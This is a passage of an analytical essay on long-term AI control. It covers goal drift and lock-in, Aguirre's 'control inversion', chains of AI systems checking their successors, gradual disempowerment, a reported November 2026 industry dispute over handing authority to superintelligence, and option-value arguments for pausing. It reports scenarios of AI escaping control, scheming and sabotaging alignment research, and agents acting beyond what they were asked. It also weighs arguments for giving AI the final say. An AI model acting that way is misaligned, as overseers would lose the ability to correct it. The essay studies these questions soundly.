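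*SGM* (2025) describes a statistical alternative, in which a system that rewrites itself has a fixed risk budget for its whole lifetime and uses a little of it on each change. The budget cannot make up for a wrong objective or an evaluator that has changed along the way. Restarting it also forfeits the lifetime guarantee unless there is a separate argument for doing so. Similarly, regulators who allowed every new programme a fresh 1 percent risk would set no limit on the total risk.

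The company could avoid further step hazard by settling on a good enough system and never replacing it. Some people think the state hazard alone would still be fatal.

### The argument that machines will drift

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has spent years explaining Landry's reasoning to AI researchers, argue that nobody can drive the hazard down far enough. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the physical material that something is made of. It concerns machinery that maintains and replaces its own parts without human help, which would include mines, factories and power stations as well as software. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, gives the argument in nine steps. Slightly condensed, the premises are:

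1. No system can fully sense, model or influence its surroundings, so its actions have effects that it did not foresee.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself keeps changing, and some changes will make parts of it more inclined to grow than anyone intended.
3. Natural selection favours the parts that persist and spread over the parts that serve the original goals.
4. Holding this selection back takes more control than any system can have.
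5. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
6. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions, and machines have the advantage in a competition between them.

The conclusion is that the machines eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values they started with. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

The argument applies even if engineers align the first system perfectly. It also applies whether people or the system itself are in charge, because if a superintelligence cannot control its own parts, its human supervisors surely can't either. Control could also be lost without any machine intending it. A cancer cell has no plan to kill its host, but it divides faster than its neighbours, and the immune system, which stops most such cells, sometimes misses one.

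Few people would dispute that a superintelligence will make mistakes, or that selection favours whatever spreads. The argument depends on the claim that selection must overpower control, for which the summary offers no proof. Ellen agrees that this claim is the crux. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a defender of the argument said the proof takes long conversations to convey and offered a summary instead.

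Ellen's main reason for the claim is that selection acts on more effects than control can. To control an effect, a system must detect it, model it, compare it with a goal and correct it, so it can control only effects it can measure. Selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part to persist, measured or not. Adding intelligence means adding components, and the number of possible interactions between components grows much faster than the number of components.

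This is a good reason to expect that some selection will go unnoticed, but not that it will overcome control. A seed company cannot track every mutation in its fields, but it can keep a variety consistent for decades by going back to stored seed. The outcome depends on whether harmful changes spread faster than somebody removes them, and comparing how many effects each process covers does not settle that.

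The summary also appeals to chaos. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the unpredictable movements of its molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence could not foresee the results of its actions for long. However, people can control things that they cannot predict far ahead. Spacecraft have stayed for decades in unstable orbits near a point between the Earth and the Sun, a real three-body problem, because engineers correct their course a few times a year. Control can work in a chaotic system if the corrections come faster than the errors grow. Ellen says that the corrections would be too slow, because inspecting a piece of code takes much longer than running it, and its effects may have spread too far by the time anyone finds the fault.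 That is possible, but it depends on how fast the faults spread, which nobody has measured because the machinery does not exist yet.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that the proofs assumed infinite time, in which everything possible happens. The commenter said that failure on a timescale that matters would require an "incompetent superintelligence" that put too little effort into watching for such effects. The summary's writer replied that the argument does not assume infinite time, and that extra effort would not help because the task is impossible in principle, but this only restates the disputed premise.

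Another reader accepted that small errors are inevitable but denied that they must compound. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by working well below the limits of what they can manage and by adding backups that cancel out errors. A superintelligence should be better at this than people.

Defenders of the argument replied that backups work well in aircraft because the software isn't constantly changing, whereas a learning system rewrites itself. They also pointed to Boeing. After two fatal crashes of its 737 Max, the company and its regulator had strong reasons to tighten their controls, but a panel covering an unused door later came off one of its aircraft in flight. One defender imagined that a worker distracted by a text message had forgotten some bolts, and that an inspector having a bad day had not checked them. Controls fail in places nobody thought to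 check. In most engineering, the number of such places falls as people learn more, but the defender argued that it never will with a superintelligence, because the system is itself learning and changing.

This amounts to claiming that the hazard rate has a floor above zero, in which case control will certainly fail eventually. The Boeing case shows that the hazard in aviation is above zero, but not that it has a floor. Flying has become far safer over the decades through investigations of accidents like this one. A stronger argument is that aviation improved by surviving its accidents, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

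Another objection was that an aligned superintelligence that understood the argument would foresee its own drift and shut itself down. The objection compared it to a villager who loves his neighbours, is bitten by a werewolf, and learns that he will kill them all at the next full moon. He would presumably kill himself first. A defender of the argument replied that the system's alignment might not last long enough, or that it might have other goals by then. The objection still has some force, because the argument allows for a system that starts out aligned and is cleverer than Landry. Such a system would have both the motive and the ability to act on the problem early.

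In another exchange, a critic argued that intelligent beings can resist an evolutionary pressure if their culture values doing so. The critic's example was India, where Hindus have declined to eat cows, a useful source of meat, for thousands of years. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need much the same environment, and that almost every machine would have to show restraint, since a small group that did not could keep growing. The last point is the strongest. It means the machines that showed restraint would have to police the others, and whether they could is again a question about control.

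Landry and Ellen describe a real way control could fail, but they have not shown that this failure is inevitable. Any estimate of the hazard should include it, especially for machinery that runs its own supply chain.

### The argument that goals can last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and ask whether someone determined to preserve a set of goals could succeed. They conclude that a dominant institution run by such systems could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

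*What is lock-in?* quotes Finnveden, who calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Such a property therefore has a small total hazard, whether it is good or bad.

The argument begins with storage. Earlier civilisations passed on their values through people and books, and both lose a lot. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think of a modern technology. With AGI, an institution could store an entire artificial mind that understood its founders' goals, and consult it about new cases. Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose the institution keeps several copies of a record, each with an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong in a year, and repairs them all once a year to match the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 percent a year with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. Every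 two extra copies cut the risk by a factor of roughly 30, so adding two copies each time the institution's age doubled would keep the total hazard from copying errors finite.

This depends on the copies failing independently, which they would not do if they were all in one building and a meteor hit it. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them. They also note that diseases evolve because genes are sometimes copied wrongly. If machines copied their software perfectly, natural selection would have much less variation to act on. This directly answers part of Landry and Ellen's argument.

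It does not answer all of it, as Finnveden and colleagues recognise. Error correction protects stored data, but an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and its goals might shift even though every computation ran correctly. They suggest several defences:

- The institution could often reset its systems to a state that it had thoroughly tested.
- When a hard question came up, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the answer.
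- Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot, and block any catastrophic action.
- If some idea kept causing trouble, the institution could keep its systems away from it.

Majority voting among copies of an AI can correct random drift in their goals, but not drift that all the copies share. The supervisors therefore need to have seen less than the systems they supervise. At the extreme, an institution trying to keep control could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no new situation tested its goals.

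The institution would also have to survive its enemies and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. If that rate held, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 37 percent. They expect AI to do much better, because an asteroid or a supervolcano does most of its damage by blocking out the sun, and machines can run on nuclear power. An institution that already dominated the world could use loyal AI systems to watch for rebels. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and, in the very long run, the exhaustion of usable energy.

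An institution would not need all this at the start. It might first invest enough in stability to expect to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on. The hazard would fall over time, as in the earlier example, because the institution would keep making itself more stable.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution, but less confident about alignment and drift, and they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They say their claim is about what is feasible, not what is likely. An advocate of the wider idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years called their own coverage of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

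More importantly, their argument is about AI with roughly human-level abilities. They think the institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem, because it would not need superhuman systems and could ban any rival systems that might outcompete its own. They add that it might have trouble monitoring an AI much more capable than its own systems. The case for lasting stability is therefore much stronger for a world that has stopped short of superintelligence, or at least stopped advancing, than for a company that replaces its research system every three months.

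Preserving goals is different from keeping people in control. An institution could follow its founders' wishes perfectly for a million years while nobody alive had the power to correct it. People would be in control only if they could still change its course, and even then they could make mistakes or be deceived.

### What the two sides disagree about

Landry and Ellen agree with the proponents of lock-in on more than their conclusions suggest. Both sides think that getting the first system right is not enough, and that the long-run future depends on whether it stays right. Both also accept that systems which learn may drift, and that stability is hard because of change.

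They disagree about whether a system could reduce this change enough. Ellen thinks the hazard will stay well above zero, or even rise, because machinery has to keep changing to survive. Parts wear out, no replacement is physically perfect, and the environment changes. Finnveden and colleagues think enough effort would keep pushing the hazard down, because the important features can stay fixed while the parts change. They think a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology could last for millions of years on Earth.

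Finnveden and colleagues have the stronger argument for stored information, where the mathematics of error correction is well established. For learning systems, neither side has much evidence. Researchers could gather more by measuring, in systems well short of superintelligence, whether undetected changes in large groups of AI systems become rarer or more common as the groups grow and run for longer, and whether resets and supervision slow those changes. However, a good result over a few years would provide little evidence about a floor of one in 10,000 a year.

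### When stable control is itself the disaster

The only failure considered so far is the loss of control. But control can also last under a dictator, and everything that makes good control last would make a dictator's control last too.

Past tyrannies ran a substantial risk of collapse. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but foreign armies ended it after 12 years. Other regimes fell because the leader died, new technology changed what people valued, or soldiers refused to fire. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI could weaken every one of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, an AI system does not age, and an army of loyal machines would not change sides. A regime that did not need its people's work would have little to fear from a strike. It could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting as much computing power as a human brain probably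 uses cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall.

The people in control might also mean well and be wrong. If the governments of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, they might well have made slavery permanent. The present generation is unlikely to be the first to make no mistakes that serious.

The total hazard of a plan for lasting control should therefore include the chance that somebody captures the controls. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, and the captors could make their position permanent, the chance of a permanent capture within 1,000 years would be about 63 percent, even if the AI never disobeyed. Companies and governments that worked only on making AI obedient might not reduce this part of the hazard, and might even increase it.

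Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to protect basic rights or to prevent anyone from locking in something worse. They suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This seems the most attractive form of lasting control, but it is harder to build than a rigid one. A vote that can correct a mistake can also give power to a tyrant, and an AI system persuasive enough to win votes could change the institution without breaking its rules.

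## Can people stay in charge of systems more capable than they are, and should they?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI with roughly human abilities could keep a society stable. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people lose control once AI far exceeds human abilities, even if it is perfectly aligned.

### The slow chief executive

A tool gives power to the person who uses it. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre writes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will give its users less power and absorb more instead. He thinks the first company to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all, so the race to build one is self-defeating.

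Aguirre considers a system under control only if people can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks this is "essentially unattainable" with a superintelligence.

Aguirre argues in part that control is a contest, and that people would lose to an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, whatever restrictions it started under. This argument has the same weakness as the comparison with Magnus Carlsen, since a good enough starting position can make up for a large difference in ability. Aguirre also points to the race between companies, the money they save by delegating work to AI, and the chance that AI systems will spread by themselves. These are good reasons to expect careless control, but governments could change at least the first two.

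His more original argument supposes that the system is on our side. In his analogy, a chief executive experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company, so a year of its business seems to her to last about a week. As Clark (2025) describes it in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but cannot wait weeks for every answer, so they find ways to work around her and try to move as much authority as possible to themselves. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

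The AI company from the earlier example could end up in the same position. If its research system did a year's work in a week but asked permission for every experiment, it would spend nearly all its time waiting. The staff would be tempted to let it decide more for itself, but then they would know less about what it was doing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this danger as a loss of control that occurs when lower-level goals stop serving higher-level ones, even if the system achieves every lower-level goal. The research system might meet all its targets for speed and accuracy while the research drifted towards something the staff would never have chosen.

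However, slowness limits how many decisions the executive can make, and she could still keep the most important ones. She could set the budget, forbid certain kinds of business, and require her approval for any merger. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people can have effective control without approving every action, for example through limited permissions, automated monitoring and well-tested emergency procedures. They still need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the system. The slow executive mainly lacks time, so she is safe only if nothing the company can do in one of her hours is both disastrous and irreversible. The staff could try to meet this condition for the research system by restricting what it can reach, but the restrictions would make it less useful, and competitors might not impose them.

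How much time people have also depends on what the AI is doing. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that major experimental and technological breakthroughs take months or years, so an explosion in AI's abilities would often happen slowly. Software is an exception because software tests can be very fast. On this view, the immediate danger comes less from an AI's intelligence than from its control over critical infrastructure. Even an AI that could manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical barriers to gain that control. But the paper accepts that its proposals would not stop a system that got past these barriers and acted before anyone could respond. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that emergency switches might not work on AI agents, which can act at superhuman speed and scale.

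Aguirre uses a more extreme analogy in an interactive version of an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Readers imagine that they are a newly made AGI, loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left detailed notes and can answer one question a week. The AGI has to make most of its judgements alone, and the fern hardly seems to be in control. But a fern has no opinion about how things turn out, while people can recognise many bad outcomes they could not have predicted. That makes people more like the slow executive, at least until the outcomes also become too complicated to judge.

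Aguirre accepts that superintelligence might be controllable by technical means if developers build formally verified systems, take extreme care and expand the systems' abilities gradually. He says this would need a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what companies are doing now than as a claim that control is impossible in principle.

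### Boards, voters and child kings

Less capable people often govern more capable ones. A company's directors may meet only a few times a year, and most of them could not do its engineers' work, but they can dismiss the chief executive. Most voters know much less about tax or defence than the officials responsible, but they can still remove a government. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and far more capable adults ran the country for him, but he still had his throne when he took charge at 22.

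Such arrangements work partly because the people at the top can judge results without understanding the work. Directors look at profits, and voters notice when prices rise. Directors and voters also get help from auditors, rival companies and opposition parties, who are about as capable as the people they check and often gain by exposing them. The experts also need the people they serve. A government can't do much without taxpayers and soldiers, and Louis's ministers drew their authority from the king.

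They also fail fairly often. Enron's board approved arrangements that helped hide the energy company's debts, and the company collapsed in 2001. Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged 12, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III.

These cases show that a gap in ability does not by itself end control. But they all involve humans, and the gap between a voter and a minister is tiny compared with the one Aguirre has in mind. A superintelligence might also produce results that people could not judge for many years, and it might not need people for anything. Checks by rivals of similar ability look more promising, but the rivals would have to be AI systems.

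*Precedents for the unprecedented* draws much grimmer comparisons, including the British colonisation of Australia and humanity's dominance over stronger but less intelligent animals. In neither case had the dominated side designed the other. People can copy an AI model, reset it, test it in thousands of invented situations and read every number inside it, which no board can do to a chief executive. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* went too far in replying that people could have no direct insight into the mental processes of any being more intelligent than they are. A weak chess player can see from a top program's evaluation which side it rates as ahead, but may have no idea why, and an overseer of AI might well need to know why.

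### Using each generation to check the next

The main reply to Aguirre is that people could work up to superintelligence in small steps. The company's staff could check a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help align and check a slightly more capable one, and so on. As in a proof by induction, if people can trust the first system, and each trusted system can reliably show that the next one is trustworthy, then people can trust every system in the chain.

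Several things must hold at each step:

1. The current system reports honestly what it finds.
2. It can judge a successor that is more capable than itself.
3. People can tell a sound assessment from one that is merely convincing.
4. The company waits for the assessment and acts on it.
5. The successor still lets people correct it, in case the assessment was wrong.

One failure could break the chain, so whether it holds depends heavily on how the risk changes from step to step, as in the example of fifty generations.

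The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have a real chance of doing so, although there are many ways to fail. His intermediate goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This AI would be far less capable than a superintelligence, so people would have a better chance of checking it. Many copies could then do far more research than human experts could finish in time. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a visit to Anthropic in April 2025, Carlsmith describes safe automation as basically the key question for solving alignment.

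Carlsmith would start by automating empirical research, because experiments provide feedback. If an AI invents a training method that is supposed to make models lie less, other researchers can try it and count the lies. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. For example, no simple experiment can settle what would count as good evidence that a much more intelligent system is honest, and human experts disagree about such questions. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical work first would help with the conceptual work later.

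The dangers he discusses match several of the conditions above. People might fail to evaluate the research properly. The AI might be scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and might sabotage the research. Companies might also not give the work enough time and computing power.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could fail catastrophically even if no AI is scheming. In the version they criticise, AI agents build an increasingly sophisticated safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for each new generation. People hand over the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform them at all the relevant alignment tasks. But many of these tasks are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise. For example, the research system might run 10,000 tests on its successor and honestly report that it passed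 them all, but overlook the one kind of situation that matters. The report would look excellent, and the company would switch on a badly aligned system.

Checking work is often easier than doing it, as with mathematical proofs, but noticing what a safety report has left out may take nearly as much understanding as writing a better one. A company could test its checkers by planting faults in a model and seeing whether they find them. This would be well worth doing, but it can't show whether the checkers would find kinds of faults nobody thought to plant.

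Automating research might also widen the gap between capabilities and alignment, which it is supposed to narrow. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. Researchers can also try again after a failed capabilities experiment, but they may not be able to recover from a failure of alignment. If the reader is right, AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research unless companies deliberately hold capabilities research back, for example by pausing it.

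Companies have started to automate their research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. It also quotes a letter of 29 November in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, warned that oversight might not keep up as AI development becomes more automated, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown that large numbers of agents could act in ways nobody had asked them to.

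This evidence counts against starting the chain with the systems of 2026, because the first system in the chain has to be trustworthy. It is less relevant to whether a chain could work if people first found a trustworthy system and took as long as they needed over each step.

If every link did hold, people could probably keep the power to stop the latest system and change its goals, since each generation would have checked that the next would accept both. But they would understand that system only through another AI's account, which is less than Aguirre asks for, though perhaps not much worse than a voter's position today.

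### Losing control without a rebellion

People might not stay in charge even if AI were perfectly obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through many small steps, without a coordinated grab for power by AI or a sudden jump in its abilities.

They start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people. Employers pay wages because they need workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have to take some notice of what those people want. If AI becomes better and cheaper in all these roles, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to serve people.

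Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI system choose its suppliers. The system does well, so rival chains copy it, and a manager who still chooses suppliers personally loses business. Eventually AI systems run whole companies. John Schulman, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, expects such companies to operate much faster than human-run ones, partly because AI systems think faster and don't need the same motivation and pay, and he thinks the same might apply to armies and governments. As wages shrink, the government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. It then has less reason to listen to workers, and the companies have more money to spend on influencing the law. People may also turn to AI for news, art and companionship, so AI increasingly shapes what they want.

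Every AI in this story may be doing exactly what its owner asks. The harm comes from competition between the owners, so aligning each system with its owner does not solve the problem. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a related fear. He worries that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though nothing dramatic has happened.

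*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation that has come to depend on an AI system may still have the authority to shut it down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards. For example, a hospital could switch off the AI that schedules every operation and orders every drug, but patients might die if no one remembered how to do that work.

One good reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Many pensioners have not worked for decades, but they still own property, collect their pensions and vote, and politicians take great care not to annoy them. If the law reserved ownership and votes for people, everyone might become something like a pensioner. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and so have a reason to keep the arrangement going. Countries that rely on oil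 revenue may be a better guide, since their governments depend less on taxing people's work. Many are autocracies. Norway is a stable democracy, but it was one long before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its people, provided they are in place first.

Another reply is that trustworthy AI advisers would foresee the problem and warn people. A warning might not be enough. Fishing fleets have often kept fishing when they knew they were depleting the stock, because any boat that stopped would only have left more fish for the others. But AI could also help people negotiate and enforce the agreements that such problems require.

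AI systems could also gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks separately whether people would then be disempowered. A country can become richer and stronger without making its neighbours poorer or weaker. But this works only if the stronger party leaves the others room to act, and competition might prevent that.

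*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism has some force. If most people lost their incomes, there might be strikes, riots or new laws against AI, and any of these could interrupt the investment that further progress depends on. Voters who see the change happening may stop it while they still can.

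Kulveit and colleagues think people could avoid disempowerment by carefully limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening their own, though this would take a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that praises their work, is gloomier and says that all the known options "seem horrible". Because the change is slow, people have many chances to reverse it, but there may never be a clear moment when they have to, and reversing it gets harder as they forget how to do the work themselves.

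### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry think that humans should eventually give up control. A handover, unlike gradual disempowerment, is a deliberate transfer of decision-making power from people to AI systems they judge trustworthy.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, according to people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

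Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what the systems judged worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

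Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", Castro reports. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had given a Harvard lecture, later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in which he used that phrase to mean that the industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

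Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, that it was "absurd" to suggest he did, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes his central distinction between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often clearly desirable. He also wrote that it might make sense to limit some automation, including AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. He complained that his rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

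Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since they concern particular jobs. The economy in which AI decides whom to reward does not fit it well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered that as a possibility, not a recommendation. He is also right that his rivals are automating much the same work as Anthropic. All these executives were competing for customers while public hostility to AI was growing, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before. Their posts are therefore weaker evidence of the companies'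 views than the systems the companies build.

### Should human control be permanent?

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the UK's prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

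The great advantage of permanent control is that people can correct an AI later if they were wrong about its values. But the people in control could be a parliament or one man with an army. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it, and a rule that protected both equally would be a bad one. Trying to keep complete control may also do harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that a government might react to a small, recoverable failure in a way that a neighbouring state takes for aggression, and so start a war.

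Strict control might waste much of what a superintelligence could do. In *Ant aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines people who devote themselves to doing what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. A disease spreads among the ants, and these people do not stop it, though they could have if they had spent some time learning about the world. This is a good argument for letting AI find its own methods and warn people of dangers they have not thought of. It is a weaker argument for giving AI the final say, because people, unlike ants, can listen to an explanation and agree to a cure.

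If Aguirre is right, nobody could keep Burnham's promise once a superintelligence existed. Governments that took the word "always" seriously would then have to prevent anyone from building one.

Others think people should keep control only until they have good reason to give it up. The writer Scott Alexander, discussed in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. He suggests they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo says the most concrete account of a handover is in *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

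The best argument for eventually handing control to AI is that human control is dangerous too. People start wars, and a dictator might seize control. Suppose that human control carries a 0.1 percent chance of permanent catastrophe each year, and that a handover today has a 10 percent chance of going permanently wrong. If research lowers the second risk by one percentage point a year, people should wait, because each year of waiting removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. Once the chance of a bad handover has fallen to 0.5 percent and is dropping by only 0.05 points a year, waiting adds more risk than it removes, so on these figures people should hand over control.

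But the calculation leaves out the value people place on governing themselves. It also depends on how likely the AI is to be trustworthy, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence. By the time of a handover, most of the evidence would probably come from other AI systems. The comparison with self-driving cars does not help much. People agree that crashes are bad and can count them, but they disagree about what a well-governed society looks like, so there is no similar statistic to show that an AI governs better. Teslo also asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Even with good reasons, a company has no authority to make this choice for everyone else.

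Amodei's position lies between these two. AI could do more and more of the work, including work that people do badly, while democratic institutions kept the right to decide what it does and to take the work back. This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but the line between doing tasks and governing is hard to maintain. A system that plans one hospital's rota is doing a task, but if it goes on to plan every hospital's budget, it is in effect deciding who gets treatment, even though no parliament voted to let AI govern. A long series of reasonable delegations could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

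People would therefore need the practical ability to take decisions back, as well as the legal right. A legislature could require every important service to show regularly that it can run for a month without its AI, or with an older and simpler one, much as hospitals test their backup generators. It could also make each delegation expire unless elected representatives renewed it. These rules would cost money and sacrifice some of AI's advantages. They would not stop a superintelligence that tried to get round them, but they would make it harder for people to give up control without noticing.

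## Is building superintelligence harder to undo than pausing?

One of the main arguments for a pause is that it is easier to undo than building a superintelligence. If a pause proved to be a mistake, governments could lift it, and people would have lost only time. But people can take work back from AI only while they can still switch it off, so nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped control. On this argument, people who are unsure whether pausing or building would be the mistake should choose to pause.

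The argument compares a pause that people can end at will with a superintelligence that escapes control. But a pause might never end, and people could switch off a superintelligence that stayed under control. A fair comparison has to weigh the chances of all four outcomes and consider whether people would learn anything by waiting.

### Option value

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open while people learn more. Economists first developed the idea for environmental decisions. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry showed that an irreversible project can be worth postponing even if it looks profitable today.

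Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model for an owner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Let B₁(d) be the benefit in the first period, where d is 1 if the owner develops the land and 0 if not. The benefit in the second period, B₂(d, θ), also depends on something the owner does not know yet, θ, such as how much people will come to value wild land. An owner who develops now cannot go back, and expects B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], where E is the average over the possible values of θ. An owner who waits, and learns θ before choosing again, expects

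B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An owner who waits but learns nothing has to choose on the averages, and expects

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first sum is never smaller than the second, because picking the better option in each case is at least as good as picking one option for every case. The difference is the option value, which does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a superintelligence. With probability 0.9 the system is safe, and building it now gains 100. With probability 0.1 it escapes control, and people lose 500. Waiting cuts the gain to 90.

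| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 |
| Wait, find out whether the system is safe, and build only if it is | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and build anyway | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31 |

The option value is 81 − 31 = 50, which equals the expected loss that the government avoids. If the government learns nothing from the pause, pausing is worse than not pausing, because the government loses something by delaying and then takes the same risk. Fisher concludes more generally that postponing a decision has value only if people learn by waiting.

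If tests during the pause would catch an unsafe system with probability s and would never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 31 + 50s. That is more than building now is worth if s is above 0.18. In this example, then, pausing is better even if the tests miss four out of five unsafe systems. The threshold is so low because the possible loss from building an unsafe system is large compared with what is lost by waiting.

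### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Society learns about the danger as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch once the extra output is greater than

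μλη × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

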